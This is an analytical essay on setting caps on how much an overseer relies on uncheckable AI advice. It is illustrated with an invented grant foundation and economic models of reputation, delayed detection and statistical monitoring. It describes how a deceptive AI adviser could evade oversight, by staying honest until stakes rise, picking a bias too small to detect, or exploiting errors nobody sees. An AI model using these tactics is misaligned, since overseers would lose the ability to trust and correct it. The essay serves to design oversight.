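# Setting limits on what an AI adviser may decide when its advice cannot be checked

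## What a delegation cap is and how it is meant to work

A delegation cap is a limit on how much someone will let depend on AI advice they cannot check. Companies, public bodies and charities use AI systems to rank applicants, pick investments and judge research plans. In much of this work, nobody can tell in advance whether the advice is right, because checking it would mean redoing the work by hand or waiting years for a result. A cap is milder than refusing the advice altogether. The person in charge follows the advice when little depends on it and asks for a human review when more does.

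Employers have long treated people this way. A new purchasing clerk may sign for a few thousand dollars alone and needs a manager's signature above that. The signing limit keeps any single mistake or theft small. It also discourages theft, since a clerk who steals a few thousand dollars gives up a salary worth many times as much. Most of the difficulty in setting a cap for an AI adviser comes from trying to achieve this second effect.

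### The foundation and its adviser

This section uses an invented example to explain its terms. A foundation gives 1,000 grants a year, averaging $200,000 each, for a total of $200 million. An AI system reads and ranks the applications. The system's developer makes a profit of $2 million a year from this work.

The *adviser* is the AI system together with whoever profits when others rely on it, here its developer. The *overseer* is the person or body that acts on the advice and sets the limit, here the foundation. The *stake* is the amount that depends on a decision, measured in a unit the overseer fixes beforehand, here dollars of grant money.

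An *uncheckable judgment* is advice whose correctness the overseer cannot establish before acting, and perhaps not afterwards either. The foundation can easily confirm that an applicant is a registered charity, but it cannot confirm, on the day it has to decide, that one malaria project will do more good than another. The *delegation cap* is the largest stake for which the foundation will act on the adviser's word alone. Above the cap, its programme officers read the applications themselves.

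The *defection gain* is what the adviser obtains by misleading the overseer, beyond what honest advice would bring it. It can be smaller or larger than the *overseer's loss*, which is what the overseer loses by following the misleading advice. Suppose the adviser ranks a weak applicant higher because the applicant buys $20,000 of the developer's software. The gain is at most $20,000, but the foundation may have wasted the whole $200,000 grant. Now suppose the adviser recommends a $200,000 grant to a start-up in which the developer holds shares. The grant might persuade private investors to invest too, and the shares might rise in value by $5 million. The foundation has still lost only $200,000 and whatever the better project would have achieved.

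The last term, the *relationship value*, is the present value to the adviser of the overseer's continued reliance on it. An adviser that misleads the overseer risks losing this value, and the case for a cap depends on the value exceeding the defection gain.

### The basic rule

To keep the calculation short, we make two generous assumptions for now. The foundation learns with certainty, one year later, whether the ranking was honest, and it drops the adviser permanently if the ranking was dishonest.

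Write v for what honest advice earns in a year and d for the discount factor, meaning today's value of a dollar that arrives next year. At d = 0.95 that dollar is worth 95 cents now. An adviser that stays honest earns v this year, then v·d in today's money from next year, v·d² from the year after, and so on. Everything after this year adds up to

v·d + v·d² + v·d³ + … = v·d/(1 − d).

That sum is the relationship value. An adviser that misleads the foundation this year still collects this year's v, adds a gain g, and earns nothing from then on. This year's v stands on both sides of the comparison and drops out. Honesty therefore pays as long as

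g ≤ v·d/(1 − d).

With v = $2 million and d = 0.95, the right-hand side is $2 million × 0.95/0.05, or $38 million. The adviser would do better to stay honest if it could get $30 million by misleading the foundation, but not if it could get $50 million.

The $38 million limit depends heavily on the discount factor, falling to $18 million at d = 0.90 and rising to $198 million at d = 0.99. The discount factor also has to cover the chance that the work ends for reasons unrelated to honesty. If there is a one in ten chance each year that the foundation moves to a cheaper competitor, the effective factor is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the limit drops to about $11.8 million. A fixed end date lowers the limit further. With one more year of work to come, the adviser has $1.9 million to lose, but by the final year it has nothing to lose, so any gain is enough to tempt it.

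The rule also needs the foundation to carry out its threat. A foundation that has let its programme officers go, and has no other way to rank 1,000 applications, may well keep an adviser it has caught. (Whether the AI system itself, as distinct from the company that sells it, values the relationship at all is a deeper doubt, and one for later.)

### From a limit on the gain to a limit on the stake

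The foundation does not control what the adviser gains. It controls how much money rides on the advice. To get from one to the other it needs a further number, the gain per dollar of stake, here written k. If each dollar of stake gives the adviser the same opportunity, the gain is k times the stake, and the largest stake at which honesty still pays is

v·d/(k·(1 − d)).

For the foundation this is $38 million divided by k.

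| Gain per dollar of stake | Largest stake at which honesty pays | In average grants |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $380 million | all 1,000; the cap never binds |
| $0.19 | $200 million | all 1,000, just |
| $1 | $38 million | 190 |
| $5 | $7.6 million | 38 |
| $50 | $760,000 | 3 |

A gain of ten cents on the dollar might be the profit on software that favoured grantees buy. A gain of a full dollar would mean that the money goes to a charity the developer secretly controls. Higher gains come from grants that lead to something larger, like the start-up investment above. All of these are possible for the same foundation, adviser and fee, and the resulting cap ranges from no limit to three grants a year. The $38 million figure is therefore of little use in setting a cap until someone estimates k.

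The value of k may also vary. A single small grant might pay for a study that a regulator later relies on, while the next hundred grants offer the adviser nothing. The foundation would then need to use the most the adviser could gain from *any* selection of grants within the cap, rather than an average over past grants.

The stake also has to include everything the adviser can influence before the next check. If a foundation limits each grant to $200,000 but awards 1,000 grants of that size based on one ranking, and checks only at the end of the year, the stake is $200 million despite the limit per grant.

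A cap changes the adviser's incentive only if the adviser's income holds up while the stake falls. The developer's $2 million fee is 1% of the grant money, so a foundation that capped the stake at $10 million might reasonably cut the fee in proportion, to $100,000. The relationship value would then fall to $1.9 million, but the possible gain from dishonesty would fall by the same factor of twenty. Honesty would still be more profitable only if k is below 19 cents, whatever the cap. To change the incentive, the foundation would have to keep paying for a ranking of all 1,000 applications but rely on the ranking alone for only some of them.

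### Where the idea comes from

Economists have analysed the underlying problem for human advisers. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone who must decide whether to trust a person of uncertain motives, when only actions can show reliability. People become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and this can sustain a long-term arrangement without a binding contract. Sobel also described when it is worth exploiting that reputation. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, applied the theory to politics and pointed out that an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend, and that a partnership lasts until someone exploits it. Roughly, a hostile adviser tells the truth as long as it would lose more by deceiving than it would gain, and stops once the stakes are high enough that it would gain more.

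If high stakes make betrayal more tempting, one precaution is to start with low stakes. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a game in which the players decide how to divide a fixed total stake over a number of periods. In each period, one player, the sender, sees a number that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The other player, the receiver, does not see it. The sender reports the number without proof, and the receiver then acts. Reporting does not itself reduce the sender's payoff. The sender wants the action to match the number. The receiver may want the same thing, or may want an action that is off by a fixed amount b, called the bias, and only the receiver knows which. One of the paper's examples is a manufacturer that recommends retail prices to a shop that may have other aims.

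In this model, the party under suspicion is the one who receives the advice. The foundation is worried about the party who gives it, so not all of the model's results apply to the foundation. The way the model sets the size of the stakes does apply.

A biased receiver who acts on the bias gets its way once, and the sender tells it nothing useful from then on. Restraint costs the receiver b² times the current stake. Acting without information costs it a quarter of the stake in a later period, because the best blind guess between 0 and 1 is one half, and the model counts errors by their square. With two periods, the biased receiver is indifferent when

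b² × first stake = ¼ × second stake,

which makes the second stake 4b² times the first. With more periods, the same ratio links each stake to the next. If b is above one half, the stakes grow, and a larger bias means a smaller start and faster growth. If b is below one half, they shrink, and the relationship starts big. At b = 1 they quadruple each time, so that over ten periods the first carries about three millionths of the total and the last carries three quarters.

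This is another form of the foundation's comparison between the gain from cheating now and what cheating now would forfeit. Part of what a biased receiver would forfeit is the chance to cheat later at a higher stake, so it may keep a clean record while it waits. Atakan and colleagues work through a case with ten periods, b = 1 and a nine in ten chance that the receiver is biased. In the equilibrium that is best for the sender, a biased receiver behaves perfectly for the first six periods, which together carry about 0.4% of the total stake. An unbiased receiver does the same, so the sender learns nothing from six clean periods. After that, the biased receiver begins to act on its bias with some probability, and a clean record becomes some evidence that the receiver is unbiased, though not much. A receiver that reaches the last period without a lapse is still as likely as not to be biased,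 and a biased one is then certain to act on its bias, with three quarters of the total at stake.

The sender accepts this because exposing a biased receiver at the outset would end all useful communication with it, and in this model the sender would rather talk to a biased receiver than to none. An overseer may not want to accept it. Suppose a hostile adviser gains one dollar per dollar of stake, and the foundation raises its cap after every honest year until it reaches $200 million. The adviser would then have a strong reason to stay honest until the cap was close to that maximum. Starting small is a sound way to approach the limit of $38 million divided by k, but it doesn't justify exceeding that limit unless honest years at low stakes are harder for a hostile adviser than for a friendly one.

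Other work on starting small points to the same conclusion in games where each player must trust the other. Atakan and colleagues trace the idea to two papers by the economist Joel Watson, from 1999 and 2002, in which some players prefer to betray their partner and others prefer to cooperate as long as their partner does. Small initial stakes let the cooperative players keep cooperating indefinitely. In the experiment reported in *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016), people played a prisoner's dilemma twice (a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect), and some of them chose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds. Those players found the division that paid best, with a second round larger than the first but not too much larger, and they gained more from it than players did when the experimenters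 imposed it. This is decent evidence that people can find a sensible way to raise the stakes, at least over two rounds and when they know what each round is worth.

The theory also assumes that last condition. In the model of Atakan and colleagues, both players see their payoffs at the end of every period, so the receiver learns what the fact was and the sender learns what the receiver did. In Watson's games, a betrayal ends the relationship immediately. The size of the possible bias is common knowledge and only its presence is uncertain, so the model supplies the gain per unit of stake, which is k in the foundation's problem. Uncheckable advice breaks the first of these assumptions by definition, and often the second. Salonen and Wiberg noted that news of another player's move may arrive late and that a full treatment should allow for this, but they deliberately left it out of theirs.

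Atakan and colleagues also point out that the threat that keeps everyone honest is not always believable. When the possible bias is large, the sender can credibly threaten to stop informing an exposed receiver, because there is nothing better to do. When it is small, both sides would be better off carrying on, so the threat may be empty. The foundation could easily face this problem, since an adviser it has caught in mild favouritism may still rank applications better than anyone else it could hire.

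### Caps in current proposals for AI agents

Designers of AI systems have begun to include caps in their plans. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sets out a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and for agents handing tasks to one another. Agents gain authority as their reputation improves. Those with little trust work under "transaction value caps" and mandatory oversight, while those with a strong reputation work with little interference. Reputation becomes an asset, because an agent that damages it earns less afterwards. This asset is equivalent to relationship value, and it creates the same incentive as in the basic rule.

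The framework's account of trust and reputation does not specify how large a cap should be. The cap applies to a transaction's price, not to what the agent might gain by abusing the transaction. Reputation comes from a verifiable history of past work, which an adviser whose judgments nobody can verify does not have. Tomašev and colleagues identify one way to game such a history: an agent can build a good record by taking only simple, low-risk tasks. The six uninformative periods in the model of Atakan and colleagues are a more awkward version of the same problem, because the suspect adviser need not choose easy tasks when the schedule meant to test it already keeps the stakes low.

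The framework's main answer for work that is hard to verify is to keep splitting a task until each piece is small enough to check. This suits software, where each part can have its own test, but a ranking of grant applications is harder to split. The foundation can check an applicant's budget, legal status and publications one by one, but those checks don't verify the judgment that one project deserves the money more than another. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that are hard to verify need either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight, which leaves the foundation with the same choice it had at the start.

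In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) define a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that an AI agent is authorised to take without asking. An action falls inside the envelope if the system is confident enough that the action answers the right request, relies on admissible evidence, follows a permitted method and has the proper authority behind it. The required confidence depends on the action's severity score and never falls as that score rises. In their example, an agent rebooking a business trip may act without asking only if the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200.

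The $200 limit works because the airline publishes the fare, so the extra cost of a bad rebooking is clear before anyone buys the ticket, and little else depends on the choice. Armesto and Kolb take the severity score as an input, which is reasonable for a paper that presents itself as a conceptual framework and a research agenda. For a grant, however, determining the score is the hard part. A $200,000 grant that the adviser recommends in good faith looks exactly like a $200,000 grant worth $5 million to the developer, and any score that the foundation computes from the size of the grant will be the same for both.

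Armesto and Kolb's framework does help with the problem of many small grants. They point out that steps acceptable one at a time may be unacceptable together, so they add a condition on the whole sequence that covers, among other things, cumulative risk. A foundation would need such a condition to keep a limit meant for one grant from allowing 1,000 of them.

### Deterring the adviser or bearing the loss

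The discussion so far has been about a *deterrence cap*, which is low enough that the adviser does not benefit from misleading the overseer. Setting one requires a bound on the adviser's gain from defecting. A *loss cap* is less ambitious. It is low enough that the overseer can bear the worst result, and setting it requires only a bound on the overseer's loss.

Suppose the foundation could write off $4 million in a year, 2% of its budget, without cutting any programme. If a misleading ranking can cost the foundation no more than the money it hands out, its loss cap is $4 million, or 20 average grants. The calculation doesn't use the developer's income, the discount factor or k, so the cap holds even for an adviser that gives no weight to its future. It also holds for an honest adviser that makes mistakes, which no deterrent can prevent.

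A loss cap has the weakness that it does not change the adviser's incentives. The adviser may mislead the foundation on all 20 grants, every year, and the foundation knows only that it can afford the loss. The estimate of that loss also has to include harm beyond the money spent, for example if a fraudulent clinic uses the foundation's name to attract patients. If each misdirected dollar could do ten dollars' worth of damage, the loss cap falls to $400,000, or two grants. Still, the foundation can judge its own losses far better than it can judge the private interests of a developer and everyone connected with that developer.

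Either cap can be much higher than the other. If the gain per dollar of stake, k, is $5, the deterrence cap is $7.6 million and the loss cap is $4 million, so a foundation that keeps to the lower cap gets both protections. If k is $50, the deterrence cap falls to $760,000. For stakes between $760,000 and $4 million, the foundation should then expect misleading advice but can tolerate the resulting losses. A foundation that does not know k cannot tell which case it is in.

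Three kinds of case make k hard to know, and they also undo the assumption that the truth comes out after a year.

The effects may come late. Suppose the adviser favours a ten-year crop-breeding programme because its developer's sister company hopes to sell the seed. The foundation cannot judge the programme until the harvests are in, and by then the developer has collected ten more years of fees. The basic rule therefore needs a correction that lowers the cap when the lag is long or when there is any chance that the foundation will never find out.

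The effects may instead be spread across many grants. The adviser might move every applicant that already uses the developer's software three or four places up the list. No single grant looks wrong, because two honest reviewers could easily differ by that much. The developer benefits from the combined effect over 1,000 grants, and a foundation that audits a handful will see nothing unusual.

The effects may also never become visible to anyone. Suppose one applicant wants to build a free alternative to the developer's main product, and the adviser ranks the proposal just below the funding cutoff. The foundation receives reports only from the projects it funds. The free product is never built, so there is no record of what the grant could have achieved or of the sales the developer would have lost.

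## How delayed, spread-out and unseen effects lower the cap

The basic rule gives a limit of $38 million if the foundation always learns the truth after one year. The limit falls quickly if the foundation may learn the truth later, or never. As before, we use invented inputs in which the developer earns v = $2 million a year and has a discount factor of d = 0.95.

### When the truth takes ten years

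Suppose the adviser recommends one bad crop-breeding programme. The foundation finds out T years later and then drops the adviser for good. The adviser collects its fee in the meantime whether or not it was honest, so it risks only the fees from year T onwards. In today's money these are worth

v·d^T/(1 − d).

With T = 10, d^T is about 0.599 and the limit is about $23.9 million. The ten-year delay removes about 40% of the deterrent.

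But the adviser need not stop at one deception. Once it has misled the foundation, it will lose the contract in year ten whatever it does next, so misleading the foundation again next year costs it nothing. The same holds every year until the first case comes to light. If each deception brings a gain g, ten years of them are worth g·(1 − d^T)/(1 − d) in today's money. Honesty pays only if that total is no larger than the fees at risk. The 1 − d cancels on both sides, which leaves

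g ≤ v·d^T/(1 − d^T),

or about $3.0 million a year.

Repetition lowers the limit far more than discounting does. Discounting the lost fees over ten years lowered the limit from $38 million to $23.9 million. With repetition, the same $23.9 million must outweigh ten yearly gains, which together are worth about eight times as much as one. The difference is larger for a patient adviser. At d = 0.99, the delay alone lowers the limit only from $198 million to $181 million, but repetition then cuts it to $18.9 million a year.

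The gain g must also be in today's money. If the developer's sister company earned nothing until it sold the first seed in year ten, the profit would have to reach $40 million by then to be worth $23.9 million now. The foundation shouldn't rely on such a delay, because the sister company's shares could rise on the day of the grant.

A long delay also increases the effect of any doubt about whether the relationship will last. With a one in ten chance each year that the foundation moves to a competitor, the basic limit was about $11.8 million. A ten-year delay reduces it to $2.9 million for a single deception and to about $530,000 a year for repeated ones. If the contract ends after five years and a deception takes ten to discover, the adviser has nothing to lose by deceiving. *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025) contains a similar result for a game of limited length,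 in which two players have agents at many locations and an alarm about cheating takes time to travel between them. If the alarm takes up to τ rounds to reach every location, a player can cheat at as many as τ + 1 locations before the other player's agents there hear of it. As the delay approaches the length of the game, cooperation becomes harder and may be impossible.

### When some deceptions never come to light

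Now suppose the foundation discovers each deception only with probability p, again after T years, and that each discovery is independent of the others. Including this year's fee, honest advice is worth v/(1 − d), or $40 million. An adviser that misleads the foundation every year earns v + g in each of the first T years, because nothing can come out sooner. It still has the contract in the following year with probability 1 − p, in the year after that with probability (1 − p)², and so on. Adding up these payments and comparing the total with $40 million gives the general rule:

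g ≤ v·p·d^T / (1 − d·(1 − p) − p·d^T).

When p = 1, this formula becomes the one for repeated deception, and when T = 1 as well, it becomes the basic rule. When T = 10 and p = 0.2, the limit is about $2.0 million a year. When p = 0, the limit is zero.

| What the foundation finds out | Largest gain that honesty withstands | In average grants, if each dollar of stake brings the adviser $1 |
|---|---|---|
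| Every deception, after one year | $38 million | 190 |
| A single deception, after ten years | $23.9 million | about 120 |
| Yearly deceptions, each after ten years | $3.0 million a year | 15 a year |
| One in five yearly deceptions, after ten years | $2.0 million a year | 10 a year |
| Nothing, ever | $0 | none |

If the foundation misses four deceptions out of five, the limit falls only from $3.0 million to $2.0 million, because an adviser that cheats every year gives the foundation a new chance to catch it every year. The foundation has about an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten deceptions.

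An adviser that plans to cheat only once has a one in five chance of losing $23.9 million, so the deception pays only if it brings in more than about $4.8 million. With opportunities worth $3 million each, a single deception would lose money on average, but deceiving the foundation every year would pay. An overseer that considers only whether a single deception is worthwhile will therefore set the cap too high.

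The limit falls faster when p is already small. It is about $890,000 a year at p = 0.05 and about $220,000 at p = 0.01. The foundation should also use the lowest p among the deceptions available to the adviser. For example, it might eventually discover 40% of the weak projects that the adviser ranked too high, but none of the good projects that the adviser ranked too low, because it never funds those. Using the average of 20% would not deter the adviser, which can choose only to rank good projects too low, as with the free alternative to the developer's main product. For that kind of deception p is zero, so no deterrence cap above zero will work, however small the gain. The foundation can still set a loss cap if it can estimate the value of the projects it never funds.

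### What patience can and cannot repair

Economists' "folk theorems" show that players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation in a repeated game, because a player who cheats would lose more from retaliation than they gain. In *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2014) asked whether such results still hold when news of a player's move arrives late or never.

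The simplest case has a known maximum delay. Fudenberg and colleagues divide the game into separate "threads", in which play depends only on earlier play in the same thread. With a ten-year lag, the foundation would have ten threads. The rankings of years 1, 11 and 21 would belong to one thread, and those of years 2, 12 and 22 to another. By year 11 the foundation knows how the year 1 ranking turned out, so each thread works like a game without delay, except that the next round is ten years away. Replacing d with d^10 in the basic rule gives v·d^T/(1 − d^T) with T = 10, the same $3.0 million a year as before.

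In the harder cases, delays have no maximum and some news never arrives. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient players can still cooperate in two settings, provided the chance that news never arrives is small. In the first, there are two players, and any news that does arrive must be almost perfectly accurate. The second allows more players and noisier news, but the players must be able to exchange messages in every period, and a player who has heard nothing must think it unlikely that everyone else has heard nothing. The paper explains that missing news must be unlikely because, if one player will probably never learn anything, the other has an incentive to ignore the future. A foundation that never hears of four deceptions in five does not meet this condition.

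The theorems would not justify a higher cap even if the foundation met their conditions. Fudenberg and colleagues take the pattern of delays as given and show that *some* discount factor is high enough for cooperation, but the foundation must work with the discount factor its adviser already has. To restore the $38 million limit under a ten-year lag, d^10 would have to equal 0.95, which makes d about 0.995. The developer would have to value next year's dollar at 99.5 cents, and a 1% annual chance of losing the contract for unrelated reasons would rule that out. The paper also leaves open how quickly delays could lengthen as players become more patient before the result fails.

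Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) reach the same limit using statistical tests in *Test-then-Punish*. Their players cannot observe each other's strategies, only the resulting moves, which are partly random. Each player keeps testing whether the other's moves fit the agreed strategy and punishes permanently once there is strong enough evidence of a deviation, much as anti-doping authorities track an athlete's blood values over time. The condition for cooperation uses the discount factor raised to the power of the expected detection time, so slower detection requires more patience. If a dismissed adviser earns nothing and an honest adviser never fails the test, the condition reduces to the formula for repeated deception, with T as the detection time.

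Capitaine and colleagues also allow for false alarms, which the foundation's formula leaves out. If there is a 5% chance that the foundation will at some point dismiss an honest adviser by mistake, honesty no longer guarantees the future fees. Their condition then lowers the limit from $3.0 million to about $2.7 million a year.

Delay can sometimes help, also because of false alarms. In *Reputation and Information Lag*, Obara and Bhaskar (2019) studied a firm whose customers learn about the quality of past products late. Even a diligent firm occasionally makes a bad product, and customers who react to every bad report will punish it unfairly. Customers who receive reports late have to judge several together and can reserve punishment for a run of bad ones. Suppose slacking would raise the firm's profit by half for one period and double the chance of a bad product. At d = 0.95, their formula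 gives the firm 50% of the ideal profit if reports arrive at once and about 74% if they arrive one period late. If reports are equally likely to arrive at once or two periods late, the average delay is still one period, but the figure falls to about 71%.

These results hold only if the firm is patient enough, and the 2019 draft is still missing two of its proofs. They also don't give the foundation a reason to welcome a ten-year wait. The benefit comes from judging several outcomes together, which the foundation can do with whatever outcomes it already has.

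### Small tilts across many grants

So far each deception has been a distinct event that someone might discover. If an adviser moves its developer's customers a few places up the list, there is no such event to discover. The foundation could only notice that its grants achieve slightly less on average than they should.

Suppose the foundation can eventually put a dollar value on what each grant achieved, and that these values have a standard deviation of $200,000, because some grants do very well and others fail completely. Suppose also that the adviser's bias costs the foundation $2,000 of value per grant and that the developer receives all of it. A standard test accuses an honest adviser 5% of the time and catches a dishonest one 80% of the time. The number of grants it needs is

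(1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / tilt)² = 7.84 × (200,000 / 2,000)² = 78,400,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% (two-sided) and 80%. At 1,000 grants a year this takes about 78 years, and by then the adviser has diverted about $157 million. A tilt of $20,000 needs only 784 grants, and the adviser has diverted about $15.7 million when the test catches it.

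A smaller tilt causes a larger total loss before anyone detects it. Halving the tilt halves the loss on each grant but quadruples the number of grants needed to detect it, so the total loss doubles.

The detection time can also serve as T in the formula for repeated deception. The last two columns below compare the adviser's yearly gain from the tilt with the largest gain at which it would still be honest. For simplicity, they assume that the foundation dismisses the adviser as soon as it has enough grants for the test.

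| Tilt per grant | Grants needed | Years | Total diverted by then | Adviser's gain per year | Largest yearly gain that honesty withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 78,400 | 78 | $157 million | $2 million | $0.04 million |
| $5,000 | 12,544 | 12.5 | $63 million | $5 million | $2.2 million |
| $10,000 | 3,136 | 3.1 | $31 million | $10 million | $11.5 million |
| $20,000 | 784 | 0.8 | $15.7 million | $20 million | $48.7 million |

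The threat of dismissal deters only tilts larger than about $9,000 a grant. An adviser free to choose its tilt would do best with about $2,800 a grant, which the foundation would take 40 years to detect. That tilt would raise the contract's value to the developer from $40 million to about $84 million.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the foundation knows exactly what honest advice would have achieved on average. If it had to learn this from a comparison group of grants ranked by its own staff, detecting the $2,000 tilt would require 156,800 grants in each group. The figures also assume that the tilt never changes. Capitaine and colleagues develop two tests. The first limits false alarms over the whole life of the relationship, but it works only against a player who deviates in the same way every time. The second judges play in batches and can handle a changing pattern,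 but it does not limit false alarms over the whole relationship.

Capitaine and colleagues treat very small deviations as harmless, since a player can't gain much from them. That is right when the deviations are small compared with the player's own payoffs. But the foundation hands out 100 times as much as the developer earns from it, so shifting 1% of the grant money to the developer doubles the developer's income.

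A cleverer scheme of rewards and punishments would not remove this difficulty. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a limit that applies to every equilibrium of a repeated game with imperfect monitoring, whether the players share their information or not:

gain from deviating ≤ √( d/(1 − d) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff ).

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the odds of what the other side observes. For a small shift in an average, it is roughly the square of the ratio of the tilt to the standard deviation. A $2,000 tilt has a detectability of 0.0001 per grant, or about 0.1 over a year's 1,000 grants. Cooperation is impossible when detectability is much smaller than 1 − d.

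The variance term matters because a punishment deters nobody unless the evidence sometimes triggers it, and noisy evidence will sometimes trigger it against an honest adviser. Suppose the foundation learns every grant's value within the year and can either employ the adviser at its usual fee or do without it. The Sugaya and Wolitzky limit implies that, to deter a $2,000 tilt, the foundation would have to do without its honest adviser about half the time, counting nearer years more heavily. For a $20,000 tilt, the share is far below 1%.

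### Why a cap per decision needs a cumulative cap

A limit on each grant cannot stop an adviser that takes $2,000 from every grant. The foundation also needs a *cumulative cap*, which limits the total stake across all decisions it has made on the adviser's word and whose results it does not yet know.

The formulas above give its size. If each dollar of stake can bring the adviser a dollar, and the truth always comes out after ten years, the foundation can let the adviser alone decide $3.0 million of grants a year. That makes about $30 million, or 150 average grants, awaiting results at any one time. As the oldest results come in clean, the foundation can award new grants in their place. The adviser cannot get around this limit by spreading its bias thinly, because even if it diverted every dollar of the 15 grants it decides in a year, it would gain no more than $3.0 million. (An adviser might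 still try to make one large decision look like several small ones, which is a problem for the worst-case method.)

The foundation would rely on the adviser alone for only 15 grants in 1,000, and its own staff would have to read the applications for the other 985. If only one deception in five is ever discovered, the number of grants left to the adviser falls from 15 to 10, and a decade without bad news would be weak evidence that a grant was sound.

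A loss cap needs the same correction. The foundation could write off $4 million in a year, but with a ten-year lag it could lose $40 million before the first result came in. If it can afford to lose only $4 million before then, the loss cap is $400,000 a year, or two average grants.

### When advice reduces checking

In practice, p depends on how hard people look, which the advice itself can affect, but the general rule treats p as fixed. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives AI advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. The person weighs the quality of the decision against the cost of gathering information, but the paper examines only what happens to the quality.

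In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Of all patients, 10% are severe cases who would gain 3 units from treatment, 30% are low-risk cases who would gain 1, and 60% would lose 3. Without AI, the doctor orders tests. The resulting decisions are worth 0.364 units per patient on average, and the tests cost 0.244. Now an AI system flags every severe case and no one else. The doctor treats the flagged patients without testing them. Treatment would harm two thirds of the unflagged patients, so the doctor neither tests nor treats anyone in that group. The tests would have identified some of the low-risk patients, but now all of them go untreated, so the value of the decisions falls to 0.300, a loss of about 17.6%.

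Every flag in this example is correct, and the doctor is better off because the savings on tests outweigh the poorer decisions. A foundation's programme officers could respond to an excellent ranking in the same way, by reading less themselves, without anyone being careless. The errors their reading would have caught would then stay hidden.

Checking can also shift towards the wrong cases. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a person sorts cases into three important categories and one routine one. The advice draws some of the person's attention to the routine category, and spending on checks falls by nearly half. Quality falls by only about 0.6%, but the advice in this example was honest.

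Chen and colleagues prove that advice can never lower the quality of decisions when there are only two possible states of the world, whatever the choices and payoffs. The doctor's problem has three. A grant application is probably closer to the doctor's problem, since a project might be excellent, merely sound, useless or harmful. The model also doesn't include an adviser with aims of its own. A dishonest adviser could presumably do more damage by choosing recommendations that make further checking look like a waste of time.

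If the foundation's staff check less, the cap should be lower. Suppose they discover one deception in five when the adviser is new, which gives a limit of $2.0 million a year. After several years of good rankings, the adviser's record looks better than ever, and the staff check less and discover only one in twenty. The limit is then about $890,000 a year, so a cap still set at $2.0 million is more than twice as high as it should be.

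Chen and colleagues recommend that audits of AI systems record how much follow-up testing and verification people do, as well as what they decide. The foundation could go further and randomly choose which applications its staff will read in full before it sees the ranking. The adviser's recommendations would then not affect which applications are chosen. They could still influence the staff who read them, unless the foundation withheld the ranking until the staff had finished.

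## Finding evidence about a gain that nobody observes

To calculate the cap, the foundation needs three numbers it cannot look up: the adviser's gain per dollar of stake, the chance of detection and the time detection takes. Economists have faced similar gaps with human advisers and have found indirect ways to estimate how much a self-interested adviser costs a client and how much fraud stays hidden. Many of these methods also work for an AI adviser, but most measure the client's loss, which can differ greatly from the adviser's gain.

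### Listing who could profit

The foundation should begin with a list of everyone who would be better off if the ranking were wrong. Next to each name goes the route by which bad advice would turn into profit, and then the trace that this route would leave. The choice of measure comes last, because a measure that suits one route may miss another completely. For the foundation's adviser, the list might start like this:

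| Who profits | Route | Trace | Measure | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's software business | Its customers move up the list | An application's rank changes when only its software changes | Paired applications | The tilt, and from it the gain |
| The developer as an investor | A grant raises the value of a start-up | Shares bought before the grant, a higher price after it | Disclosed holdings and share prices | The gain |
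| A sister company that sells seed | A ten-year programme ties farmers to its seed | Supply contracts and early sign-ups | Surrogate index | The foundation's loss |
| The developer's main product | A free rival falls just below the cutoff | The rejected application | A fresh reading by outside experts | The detection probability |

The start-up is the simplest of these cases. If the developer's shares rise in value by $5 million after a $200,000 grant, the gain per dollar of stake is $25, and the $38 million limit allows a stake of only $1.52 million. The foundation can require the developer to disclose its holdings as a condition of the contract. The estimate assumes that the disclosure is complete and that the grant caused the rise. It fails if an employee's relative owns the shares, or if the shares have no price because nobody trades them.

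The free rival will never produce a result to study, so its rejected application is the only evidence of this kind of deception. A foundation that deletes rejected applications destroys that evidence.

The list can only contain routes that somebody has thought of. Outside experts can add to it, and the scenario method has a procedure for asking them.

### Comparing advice with and without an interest

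An estate agent usually knows more about the local market than the client does, and earns a small percentage of the sale price. Holding out for a better offer means more work for the agent and very little extra commission. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared agents' sales of their own homes, where they keep the whole price, with sales of other houses with similar recorded features. The agents' homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

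This estimate of the client's loss also puts loose bounds on the agent's gain. Suppose, for illustration, that a client's house sells for $300,000 and the agent personally keeps 1.5% of the price. Selling it as agents sell their own houses would bring in another $11,100, of which the agent would receive about $167. An agent who hurries the sale must therefore value the saved effort and waiting at more than $167. The same agent, selling a similar house of their own, puts in the effort and waits to earn the extra $11,100, so must value avoiding both at less than $11,100. After the lost $167, the agent's gain from hurrying the client is between nothing and about $10,900. The estimate of the client's loss is fairly precise, but an overseer would struggle to set a deterrence cap from such a wide range for the agent's gain.

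The comparison assumes that agents' homes differ from their clients' only in ways that the data record. Agents may buy better houses than the records show, or may be more patient sellers than most people. In either case, part of the 3.7% has nothing to do with bad advice.

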